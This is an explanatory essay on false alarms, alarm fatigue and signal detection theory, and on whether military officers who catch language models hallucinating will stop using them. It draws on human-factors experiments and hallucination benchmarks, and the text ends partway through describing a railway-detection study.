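# False alarms, alarm fatigue and the disuse of language models in the military

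## The analogy between false alarms and hallucinations

A false alarm is an alert for a condition that is absent. People who get many false alarms from a warning system tend to respond more slowly to later alerts or ignore them, even though one of those alerts will eventually be true. Researchers have studied this pattern since at least the 1980s, and operators in aviation, medicine and air defense have all encountered it. Armed forces are now giving their staffs large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini. These models sometimes invent facts, and officers who notice enough of these errors may stop using them, even for work they do well. Whether the evidence on false alarms supports that prediction depends on how similar the two kinds of error are and on what people do after they notice one.

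The evacuation alarm in Carnation, a small town in Washington State, has sounded several times when there was no emergency. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site in the hills and waited for the residents, but "nobody's coming up", the mayor told the magazine Nautilus. One resident expected to feel a rush of panic at the next alarm and then wait to find out whether it was real, but added that waiting was probably the wrong decision.

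In a hypothetical military counterpart, a staff officer asks a language model for a two-page brief on river crossings. The brief is clear and well organized, and four of the five army manuals it cites check out, but the fifth does not exist. The officer deletes that citation, sends the brief up the chain of command, and writes the next one without the model.

### Alarms and the people who answer them

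An alarm system classifies a situation as normal or critical, so it can make two kinds of error. It can alert when nothing is wrong, which is a false alarm, or stay silent when something is, which is a miss. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) points out that technical limits and noisy data make some of both errors unavoidable. A nuisance alarm is technically correct but calls for no action, as when a smoke detector reacts to smoke from burnt toast. The distinction matters to engineers because a better sensor would prevent false alarms but not nuisance alarms.

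The base rate and the positive predictive value describe what an operator experiences. The base rate is how often the condition occurs among the cases the system examines, and the positive predictive value is the share of the system's alerts that are true. Manzey and colleagues argue that operators can form a rough picture of the predictive value because they see how often alerts turn out to be true, but that they cannot see the system's underlying technical error rates. They also divide dependence on an alarm into compliance, which is acting when the system alerts, and reliance, which is neither acting nor checking when it is silent. For a language model, compliance would be acting on its recommendation.

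The cry-wolf effect is a weaker or slower response to alerts, including true ones, because earlier alerts proved false. Researchers usually credit the idea to the psychologist Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, although the book's chapter titles use the term "false alarm effect". Breznitz treated the effect as a loss of credibility. The book has chapters on the pacing of warnings and the probability of the threat, and one on attempts to restore credibility by explaining what caused the false alarms.

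Alarm fatigue is a wider term for any reduced response that comes from exposure to many alarms. It has at least three possible causes. An operator may expect the alarm to be false, may believe it but be too busy with other work to answer it (overload), or may have grown so used to the sound that it no longer draws attention (habituation). These causes are hard to tell apart by observation, because in each case the operator doesn't respond. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, tried to separate some of them by giving 138 students alarms of varying reliability and urgency while they worked on tasks of varying difficulty. Reliability affected the students' responses, and urgency and task difficulty each had a modest effect.

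This complicates any comparison with language models. Distrust could carry over fairly directly. Overload fits less well, since a program that responds only when someone types a question does not pile up unanswered alerts. Studies of hospital nurses who miss alarms because there are hundreds per shift may therefore be of little help in understanding an officer who has caught a chatbot in four errors.

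### Trust, use, and the ways use goes wrong

A 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, which supplied much of the field's vocabulary, distinguished the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch the automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the people who will work with the result. Parasuraman and Riley wrote that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often occur because designers ignored the base rate when they set the alarm's sensitivity. They also warned that the factors influencing use interact, and that individuals differ so much that use is hard to predict.

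Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), give examples of both misuse and disuse. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is that some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

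Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an aid's output instead of checking for themselves. Mosier and Skitka, who coined the phrase in 1996, described it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, opens with a crash that fits this description. In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 descending to Cali, Colombia, typed part of a radio beacon's code into the flight computer and chose the first beacon on the list that came back. That beacon was in Bogotá, several dozen miles behind them. The aircraft began to turn toward it and hit a mountain.

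Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Experimenters often measure automation bias by how many people follow wrong advice, and algorithm aversion by how many reject correct advice, so the same group can show both.

Trust is separate from all of these. Lee and See define it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Use is a behavior, and although people tend to use what they trust, other factors also affect whether they do. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Presumably the reverse also happens, and an officer with a brief due in twenty minutes will use a model that he or she doubts.

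Dzindolet and colleagues recount an experiment by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s that gives a reason to distinguish trust in automation from use of it. Participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurization plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to the automation, and one subsystem failed periodically. Participants rarely switched to manual control after a failure, although an earlier theory held that trust would drop sharply and recover slowly. Once they had settled on manual or automatic control for a subsystem, they mostly kept to it for the session, even through failures. A survey in which officers report less trust in a language model after an error is therefore weak evidence that they have stopped using it.

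### What a language model does for a staff, and how often it is wrong

Much of a military staff's work is preparing documents. Officers summarize incoming reports, write orders and briefs, and develop courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. A language model can draft any of these within seconds or minutes of a written request. Used this way, it is a decision-support system, software that offers information or recommendations while a person makes the decision.

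A language model generates text one piece at a time. It computes which continuations are likely, given the words so far and the patterns it learned from its training text, and adds one of them. Army manuals have numbers and titles in a regular form, so a model can generate a correctly formatted citation whether or not the manual exists. The same process produces both true and invented citations, so they read equally well.

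A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. *HemingwAI* (Adams and Banerjee, 2026) traces hallucinations to gaps and biases in the training data, limits in what the model has learned about the world, and a lack of anchoring in outside sources. Adams and Banerjee both work for ASRC Federal, a defense contractor that has built a tool to detect hallucinations, so they have an interest in the problem being serious. They distinguish output that contradicts the user's material from output that nobody can verify against any trusted source. An officer can catch a contradiction by rereading the supplied report, but would have to search for a cited manual to discover that the model invented it.

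How often this happens depends heavily on the model, the task and the way of counting. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the larger current tests, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, to measure what models can recall and whether they recognize the gaps in their knowledge. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind it, keeps the results current. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partially. A model that often declines can therefore have a low rate and still be of little help. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model with 1.7 billion parameters, is third at 8%, presumably because it declines a great deal.

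The most accurate model on the same test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, which is correct answers minus wrong ones, is 67, and that implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, with the remaining 9 or so declined or only partly answered. Three quite different error rates follow from these numbers:

| Way of counting | Calculation | Result |
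|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among all questions | 12 of 100 | about 12% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly (the official hallucination rate) | 12 of 21 | about 57% |
| Wrong answers among all full answers given | 12 of 91 | about 13% |

The last row is closest to what a user experiences. It corresponds to the share of an alarm's alerts that are false, while the official rate is closer to the technical false-alarm rate, which operators never see. A reader who hears that the best-informed model "hallucinates 57% of the time" will think much less of it than someone who uses it every day does.

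These figures also change quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the preceding version, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, a record at the time, and gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the rest. That is about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions, twice the figure for its successor, which was tested on a harder set because the firm had removed the questions that most models had mastered in an October update. An officer whose distrust dates from the spring may be judging a program that is no longer in service.

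All of these rates come from tests of recall, with questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Staff officers often ask a model to summarize a report instead. The software company Vectara tests this task by having models summarize articles from a private collection and measuring how consistent the summaries are with the articles. A model's rate on one task is a poor guide to its rate on the other. For some work, a rate may also be the wrong measure. In its version of a legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to a document that meets every grading criterion but contains one material hallucination, and a commander might well judge a brief the same way.

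### The argument from analogy

With the terms in place, the reasoning that leads from false alarms to abandoned language models comes to four premises.

1. False alarms lower people's response to later true alarms.
2. Hallucinations are errors of a similar kind.
3. Military users will notice them.
4. They will therefore use the model less than its accuracy warrants.

The first claim is only about alarms. Decades of experiments and operational records support it, though their results vary more than one might expect on how large the effect is and when it appears.

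The analogy between false alarms and hallucinations has some merit. In both cases a machine reports something false, and whoever believes it wastes effort or does harm. But an alarm interrupts people so that they will act, while a model usually answers a question that someone chose to ask. How far the analogy holds depends largely on that difference.

The third premise may be the one most likely to fail. A crew can normally tell that a fire alarm was false by looking for the fire, but an officer discovers that a manual was invented only by trying to find it. Errors that nobody notices do not reduce trust, so the cry-wolf effect is unlikely where officers rarely check. The likely result is then misuse, with officers passing on false statements in good faith, rather than the disuse that the argument predicts.

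The fourth premise is the prediction that people who notice hallucinations will use the model less, and that they will then use it too little. Dzindolet and colleagues count failing to depend on an aid as disuse only where depending on it would have brought more gain or less loss. Where ignoring the aid gives a better result, ignoring it is rational and continuing to depend on it would be misuse. They add that the rational choice depends on the gap between the aid's reliability and that of the person working alone, who also makes mistakes.

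Suppose the officer with the missing manual takes 90 minutes to write a brief by hand. The model drafts one almost instantly, and checking every statement in the draft takes 30 minutes and catches all the errors. The officer then saves an hour per brief even if every draft contains a fabricated citation, so going back to writing by hand would be disuse. But if the sources are on a network that is slow to search, and checking takes two hours, the officer should go back to writing by hand, even though the hallucination rate is the same. Skipping the check makes sense only if the probability of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, is less than the value of the time spent checking. That may be true for a summary of a routine newsletter, but it is unlikely to be true for a course of action.

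An officer can also stop using a model for some tasks and keep using it for others. Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, and functional specificity as the degree to which a person trusts some functions of a machine and distrusts others. An officer who stops asking a model for citations but still asks it for drafts may have well-calibrated trust in both functions. The usage logs would show only that the officer now sends the model fewer requests.

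## Why an accurate warning system can give mostly false alarms

Whether an operator who ignores an alarm is underusing it depends partly on how often the alarm is right, and even a well-built system can give mostly false alarms. A detector can catch 99% of threats, react to only 1% of harmless cases, and still give about ten false alarms for every true one. This happens mostly because threats are rare, and partly because designers have good reasons to set alarms to sound on weak evidence.

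### Signal, noise and the threshold

Signal detection theory dates from the 1940s and deals with decisions based on uncertain measurements. The condition of interest is the signal, and anything else that can produce a similar measurement is noise. A smoke detector, for example, measures particles in the air. The reading is usually low when there is no fire, but cooking or dust sometimes raises it. It is usually high during a fire, though a small, distant fire may barely register. A graph of how often each reading occurs has two overlapping bell-shaped curves, one for times with a fire and one for times without. A reading in the overlap could come from either.

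A detector's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the curves coincide and the detector does no better than chance. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people work with unreliable aids, describes a d′ of 5 as near perfect. Sensitivity depends on the sensor and the software behind it. Somebody has to separately choose the alert threshold, the reading above which the alarm sounds.

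Besides misses and false alarms, any threshold produces two kinds of correct result: hits, when the alarm sounds for a real threat, and correct rejections, when it stays silent without one. Schuler gives an example with 100 cases, 40 of which are threats:

| | Threat present | Threat absent |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 32 hits | 24 false alarms |
| No alert | 8 misses | 36 correct rejections |

The hit rate is 32 of the 40 threats in the left column, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is 24 of the 60 harmless cases in the right column, or 40%. The positive predictive value is 32 of the 56 alerts in the top row, or 57%. Calculating the positive predictive value from the other two rates also requires the base rate.

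Lowering a warning system's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots a collision alert to use during a simulated flying task with 80 passing aircraft. With a high threshold, the alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. With a lower threshold, it missed 4 and gave 16 false alarms, so the total remained 20 errors.

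Designers typically choose a low threshold, Wickens and Colcombe write, because they assume that a miss costs more than a false alarm. How low it should be has an exact answer if the designer can put numbers on those costs. By the rule that Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, set out, the alarm should sound when the reading is at least β* times as likely with a threat as without one, where P is the base rate and

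β* = [(1 − P) / P] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

If one case in 1,000 is a threat and the two errors are equally harmful, β* is 999, and the alarm should sound only if a threat is at least 999 times as likely as noise to produce the reading. If a miss is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm, β* is 1, and the alarm should sound as soon as a threat is more likely than noise to produce the reading. A commander might well accept 999 needless trips to the shelter to avoid one strike on a full barracks.

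### How rarity swamps accuracy

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alert is true. With a hit rate h, a false-alarm rate f and a base rate P,

positive predictive value = hP / [hP + f(1 − P)]

The share of alerts that are true equals the share of all cases that are hits divided by the share of all cases that set off the alarm, rightly or wrongly. Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases are threats, and a system has a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. It detects 99 of the threats. It also gives false alarms for 999 of the 99,900 harmless cases. The operator therefore hears 1,098 alerts, of which 99, or about 9%, are true.

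An alert still raises the chance of a threat 90-fold, from 0.1% to about 9%. If the two curves are equally wide, these rates imply a d′ of about 4.65, close to Schuler's near-perfect 5, and a threshold where the curves cross (β = 1). This threshold is reasonable, since it is the best one for a designer who considers a miss 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Raising it until the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1% would make about half of the alerts true, but the system would then miss 6 threats in 100 instead of one.

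The base rate changes the picture far more than any realistic improvement in the sensor. For the same detector:

| Base rate | Share of alerts that are true | False alarms per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 101 |

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this argument about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of a sensitive system's alarms would come before a real one. The proportion can be even smaller in cyber defense. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large site where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. The detector in the table would have the same proportion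 of true alerts if roughly one case in a million were an attack. The same arithmetic would apply to a language model that screened messages for threats.

Alerts are more often true in laboratory experiments, because experimenters usually make threats much more common than they are in real life. In Wickens and Colcombe's simulation, 46 of the 80 aircraft were on a conflicting course, so 72% of the alerts were true even with the low threshold. If one aircraft in 1,000 were on such a course, about one in 500 of the same aid's alerts would be true.

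### When ignoring an alert is the better choice

An operator who hears an alert has to decide whether it is worth acting on. Suppose that a justified response gains B, compared with doing nothing, and that a needless response costs C. If the alert has a chance p of being true, responding is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. Responding is therefore better whenever

p > C / (B + C)

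When 9% of the system's alerts are true, whether the operator should respond depends on B and C. With B = 19 and C = 1, the cutoff is 1/20, or 5%, so the operator should respond. Responding gains about 0.8 per alert on average, even though about ten in eleven alerts are false. If B is only 4, the cutoff rises to 20% and responding loses about 0.55 per alert on average, so the operator does better to ignore every alert, even though some are true.

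Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, reach an equivalent rule, that a person who hears an evacuation order should leave if the chance of a real threat exceeds the loss from leaving divided by the loss that leaving would avoid. In their model, if the authority orders an evacuation whatever its sensors show, the order contains no information and should not change people's estimate of the danger. The model also lets the authority and the evacuee value losses differently, since they may disagree about the value of a day's work or a life. Ignoring an alert can therefore be right by an operator's own valuation of the losses but wrong by the employer's.

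So far the operator has had only the alert to go on, but many operators can also look out of a window, at a radar screen or at a patient. Meyer and Kuchar treat such an operator as a second detector, who should demand less evidence of a threat after an alert and more when the system is silent. In their example, the operator and the aid are equally sensitive, with a d′ of 1, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. Their figures imply that an operator who adjusts perfectly will still dismiss about 21% of the false alarms and 3% of the true alerts, because the operator's own evidence outweighs the alert.

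Distrusting a poor aid also does little harm. By Meyer and Kuchar's calculation, an aid half as sensitive as the operator raises the best possible sensitivity (d′) only from 1 for the operator alone to about 1.08 for the pair, and an operator who trusts the aid too much can do worse than one working alone. Distrust becomes harmful when the aid is much better than the operator.

A record of unanswered alarms is therefore not enough to establish disuse. Staff who left 90% of alarms unanswered may have been negligent or may have been following a sensible policy. By Dzindolet and colleagues' definition, disuse occurs only when relying on the aid would have been better. To show that, an investigator needs to know the alarms' positive predictive value, the stakes, and what else the operator could see at the time.

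### Compliance and reliance

The positive predictive value matters for compliance but not for reliance. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) analyzes the two as separate responses to a warning system. Its example is a cockpit warning for ice in the carburetor, which can cause the engine to fail. A pilot complies by acting on the warning, and relies on the system by leaving the carburetor alone when there is no warning.

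False alarms should lower compliance because they make alerts less believable, and misses should lower reliance because they make silence less believable. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses, so compliance should fall while reliance rises. In the worked example with one threat per 1,000 cases, silence is wrong only about once in 99,000 cases. A pilot with such a system might reasonably doubt every warning but never think to check for ice without one.

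The effect on the pilot's other work is harder to predict. Wickens and Colcombe point out that a pilot who trusts the system when it is silent can stop watching the raw data and concentrate on flying. They add that a low threshold also causes more interruptions if the pilot still checks each alert eventually. It is also not settled whether compliance and reliance are independent. Schuler describes the evidence as mixed, with false alarms affecting both in some experiments.

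If false alarms do lower compliance, the designer's calculation of the best threshold is incomplete, because it counts only the immediate harm of a false alarm. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, simulated the longer-term harm for flood warnings. In their model, public trust rises by a fixed step after each correct warning and falls after each false alarm or miss, and people with more trust prepare better. They first left trust out and assumed that preparing was free, and the best policy was to warn at the slightest chance of a flood. Adding trust, with preparing still free, made the best threshold relatively high, because each false alarm added to the damage from later floods, an effect they call an "implicit cost". In one run, a string of false alarms over about ten years wore down trust, and a flood twelve years later did more damage than in the version without trust,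 although the warning was accurate.

The choice of threshold mattered more in simulated societies with high levees. Floods were rare there, so forecasters had few chances to regain trust with a correct warning. In this model, a low base rate thus makes most alerts false and makes true ones too infrequent to restore the lost trust. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for trust is simple and lacks full empirical support, and that researchers still dispute whether the cry-wolf effect occurs with weather warnings.

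### What people stop learning when they stop responding

Trust can recover in the flood model because everyone finds out whether the river flooded, but an operator who has stopped responding to alerts may not find out whether they were true.

If alerts are independent of each other, about 39% of operators using the system whose alerts are true 9% of the time will find that their first ten are all false. Responding is still worthwhile at stakes of B = 19 and C = 1, so an operator who gives up at that point is making a mistake, but would have to check more alerts to discover it. A colleague who happened to get a true alert in the first week will probably keep checking and eventually learn fairly accurately how often the system is right.

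Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, analyzes this asymmetry, known as the hot stove effect. People return to options they overrate and so discover the error, but they avoid options they underrate, so that error persists. Denrell shows that this happens even when people only try an underrated option less often. In one example, a learner tries an option twice, and its true average value is zero. If the two results average above zero, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. An initial estimate of +1 then shrinks to 1/6 on average, while an initial estimate of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. About 59% of such learners end up with a negative estimate, even though each estimate is just the average of the results they saw. The bias fades as the number of trials grows, so it persists in people who have nearly stopped trying the option.

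How much of this applies to an alarm depends on whether people learn if it was true even when they ignore it. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, distinguish automation whose performance people can observe at any time from automation whose performance they can observe only while using it. Air traffic controllers can see how well a radar is working even when they don't accept its information, but people can find out how well a photocopier sorts pages only by letting it sort some. A fire alarm is more like the radar, since people in the building will normally learn of a real fire. An alert about an intruder in a computer network can be more like the photocopier. If the analyst doesn't investigate a true alert and the intruder does no visible damage, the analyst can't tell it from a false one and may well count it as a false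 alarm.

Some evidence suggests that the same mechanism affects trust between people. In a study in *Psychological Science*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning showed participants short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one in an economic game. Participants underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Those who learned how every stranger would have behaved were less cynical than those who learned this only about the strangers they had chosen to trust.

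Distrust may fade even without feedback. In Gao and Lee's model, operators who get no information about the automation drift back toward their initial beliefs, so an operator who had high hopes for a system but a bad first month could eventually try it again. In Denrell's model, the same operator would keep the bad impression until new results changed it.

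## Laboratory experiments on aids that give false alarms

In a laboratory, experimenters can set the share of alarms that are true and count how many alarms participants answer. Most of these experiments have participants respond to alarms while doing a continuous task, such as using a joystick to hold a cursor on a drifting target. Answering an alarm takes attention away from that task, so participants have a reason to ignore alarms they doubt.

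### Answering about as often as the alarms are true

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, reported on the 138 students from Bliss's 1993 dissertation. Alarms interrupted the students during a demanding hand-and-eye task, and 25%, 50% or 75% of them were true. The alarms were green, yellow or red lights with cockpit sounds of matching urgency. About 90% of the students showed probability matching, which means they answered alarms at a rate close to the share that were true, or roughly three in four when 75% were true and one in four when 25% were. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none. By Schuler's account, these students ignored the alarms that were 25% reliable and answered the ones that were 75% reliable.

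Matching is a cry-wolf effect, and usually a poor strategy. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the student has only the alarm to go on, and 75% of alarms are true, then answering every alarm is right 75% of the time. Answering a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), so the all-or-none minority did better. The loss can be much larger when threats are rare. With the detector whose alerts are true 9% of the time, and stakes that make answering worth about 0.8 per alert, an operator who matched would answer 9% of the alerts and gain about 0.07 per alert instead of 0.8, which is disuse in the strict sense. A mixed response isn't always a mistake, though, because the other task may be harder to leave at some moments than at others.

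*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured how quickly people responded to warnings rather than how often. Participants earned bonuses or paid penalties depending on how accurately they performed a tracking task and how quickly they responded to warnings. When most warnings were true, people responded fast. At middling to low predictive values (the share of warnings that were true), response times formed a fast cluster and a slow one, and at low values nearly all were slow. The two clusters suggest that people decided each time whether to drop the tracking task at once or leave the warning for later. Getty and colleagues concluded that these strategies were essentially optimal for the payoffs. Someone who saw only the slow responses might have mistaken this strategy for alarm fatigue.

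How people respond to alarms depends heavily on whether they can check them before acting. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments in a simulated chemical plant, where the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check, most came to answer nearly all alarms or nearly none, and they ignored nearly all only when half or fewer were true. Schuler recounts that participants who could check ignored far fewer alarms, even when checking took more work. They went back to ignoring alarms when their second task became more demanding.

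Schuler also pooled 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. When the predictive value fell by ten percentage points, the share of alarms that people acted on without checking fell by about seven points. The share that they checked rose by about five points, though only three articles reported that figure. Below a predictive value of about 70%, people checked more alarms than they acted on without checking. If officers behave in the same way, they will probably respond to an unreliable language model first by checking it more, and abandon it mainly where checking is slow or they are overloaded.

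People usually adjust only partly to an aid's reliability, whether it is good or bad. In an earlier experiment by Meyer, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), participants only partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, and kept responding to non-valid ones to the end. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* found that people underused a good aid, which had a fairly high sensitivity (d′) of 3 and gave an estimate of its certainty with each judgment. People who used it did little better than the least efficient models of teamwork predicted, and they made much poorer use of it than pairs of people make of each other. Schuler reports that Bartlett and McCarley (2021) tested aids that were 60% to 96% reliable and found that people got closer to the best possible result with the weaker ones. People seem to give bad aids too much weight and good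 ones too little. This evidence suggests that people could underuse an accurate aid even without a run of conspicuous errors.

### False alarms against misses

Testing whether false alarms reduce only compliance with alerts, and misses only reliance on silence, requires aids that each make only one kind of error. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) built two such aids for *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, one that gave only false alarms and one that only missed events.

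The experimenters divided 32 undergraduates into four groups of eight. Each student tracked a target with a joystick while checking whether the reading on a gauge had left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. After practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure that the student had to report by pressing a key. One group had no aid, and a second had a voice alert that was always right. The third group's alert caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were therefore right on 48 of 80 trials, or 60%. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

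| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with 32 false alarms | Aid with 32 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| True alerts the student agreed with | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Correct silences the student agreed with | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Aid's errors the student agreed with | – | – | 35% | 5% |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid detected failures worse than students with the miss-prone aid or no aid. The agreement rates indicate that misuse of the aid did most of the harm. These students agreed with 35% of the false alarms, or about 11 of the 32. Disuse, as in the cry-wolf effect, contributed very little. Although 44% of their alerts were false, they still agreed with 93% of the true ones, almost as many as the group with the perfect aid.

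More surprisingly, the false alarms also reduced reliance, because they made the students doubt the aid's silence. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error in the seconds before any failure or alert, when the aid was silent. Silence from the false-alarm-prone aid always meant that the gauge was fine, so the students could have kept their eyes on the target until the voice spoke. They evidently didn't, since their average error was 243, against roughly 100 to 130 for the groups with a perfect aid or none. The group whose aid missed failures, and who did have reason to watch the gauge, averaged 182, although the gap between 243 and 182 could be chance in groups this small.

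In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, participants flew a simulated drone while an aid monitored its systems. The aid was perfect, 60% reliable with mostly false alarms, or 60% reliable with mostly misses. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms drew participants' gaze toward the system gauges and away from their other tasks.

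However, whether false alarms do more harm than misses depends on the experiment. Gérard and Manzey (2010) varied the rates of both widely in the chemical-plant simulation. According to Schuler's summary, people's unchecked compliance with alerts fell by about a quarter when the share of true alerts dropped from 90% to 70%. Their unchecked reliance on silences fell by the same amount when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. These participants were far more sensitive to misses than to false alarms, perhaps because they especially wanted to avoid overlooking a fault.

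### Slower responses and better flying

Wickens and Colcombe's result seems to contradict that of the gauge experiment. Their student pilots tracked a target with the left hand and watched a traffic display in the corner of the screen, where a new aircraft appeared every ten seconds. When they judged that an aircraft would come within three miles, they clicked on it to send it left or right. Twelve pilots used an alert with a high threshold, and another twelve used one with a low threshold, which gave more false alarms and fewer misses.

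The group with more false alarms flew better, with an average tracking error about 11% lower than the other group's (245 against 274). But these pilots took about a second longer to respond to conflicts in some conditions, mainly when the tracking was easy, and did not respond faster in any. Wickens and Colcombe attribute the better flying to the alert missing fewer conflicts, which let pilots rely on its silence and shift some of their attention from the traffic to flying. They attribute the slower responses to a cry-wolf effect, in which more false alarms made pilots less compliant and so slower to switch from the tracking to the alert.

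The delay may even have helped the pilots tell conflicts from harmless passes. Their sensitivity rose from a d′ of 1.89 to 3.38, although the alert itself was hardly more sensitive than before. Wickens and Colcombe think part of the gain arose because two aircraft on converging paths are easier to judge a second later, but they admit that they can't fully explain such a large gain. The comparison is between two sets of twelve people, so some of the gain may be a difference between the groups.

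Differences between the two designs may explain why tracking improved here and got worse in the gauge experiment. Lowering the threshold on the traffic display added six false alarms and removed six misses, so the pilots may have benefited from fewer misses and lost little to the extra false alarms. Dixon and colleagues added 32 false alarms to an aid that never missed anything, so no reduction in misses could offset the harm. False alarms also made up 44% of their aid's alerts, compared with 28% for the pilots' standard alert.

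The evidence that the pilots complied less is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Besides overall response times, Wickens and Colcombe measured how fast pilots responded when the alert was right. By that measure, pilots complied more with the standard alert when its threshold was low. Wickens and Colcombe describe the cry-wolf effects in their data as minor, and warn that the effects could grow where fewer than half of alerts are true.

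### The estimate that an aid below 75% is worse than none

The students who did worse with a false-alarm-prone aid than without one fit a more general pattern, in which an aid stops helping once it is too unreliable. Researchers, including Wickens and Colcombe, often put that point at about 75% reliability. The figure comes largely from a review by Wickens and Dixon (2007) of 35 results from 20 studies that compared people using a diagnostic aid with people doing the same task by hand. They fitted a line relating the aid's reliability to how much it helped or hurt performance. According to Schuler, the line crosses from helping to hurting at 70% reliability, and reliability explains 41% of the variation in the results.

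Other factors account for more than half of the variation, so some aids below the threshold will help and some above it will do harm. The threshold must also depend on how well people manage without an aid. An officer who reads no Russian may gain from a translation aid that is right 60% of the time, while a fluent officer would be better off without it.

Wickens and Colcombe note that people often keep depending on an aid whose reliability is below the threshold, even when they would do better without its advice. If they ignored the aid, it should in principle never make them worse off. Wickens and Dixon found that people with poor aids kept up their performance on their other task and let the aided one suffer. The estimate of the threshold is therefore at least as much evidence of misuse as a warning about lost trust.

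The reliability threshold is also a poor guide when threats are rare. "Reliability" here is the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those where it correctly stays silent. That is a reasonable summary when half of the cases contain a threat, as in the gauge experiment. But if one case in 1,000 is a threat, an alarm that never sounds is 99.9% reliable. At the same threat rate, a detector with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate is 99% reliable, well above the threshold, yet 91% of its alerts are false.

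### Errors that look easy to avoid

People judge some errors more harshly than others. *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by human operators undermine trust in automation aids* (Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, 2006) found that people distrust a detection aid, and underestimate its reliability, when it fails on images that seem easy to them. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) connects this finding with evidence that people judge what a machine can see by what they can see themselves. By this reasoning, a machine that misses a target a person could spot at a glance must be bad at the whole job.

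Citing an army manual that doesn't exist seems to be an error of this kind, because a clerk could avoid it by checking the shelf. An officer who catches a language model doing this may conclude that it can't be trusted to summarize either, although its error rates for citing and summarizing differ. A subtle mistake about the load limit of a pontoon bridge might reduce the officer's trust less, even though it would do more harm to the operation.

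In three experiments with 33 people each, Müller tested the effect of easy errors and the ranking of misses and false alarms. Participants saw 48 sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks. Red patches marked the people that an AI had supposedly detected, though Müller had placed the patches by hand. Participants then rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

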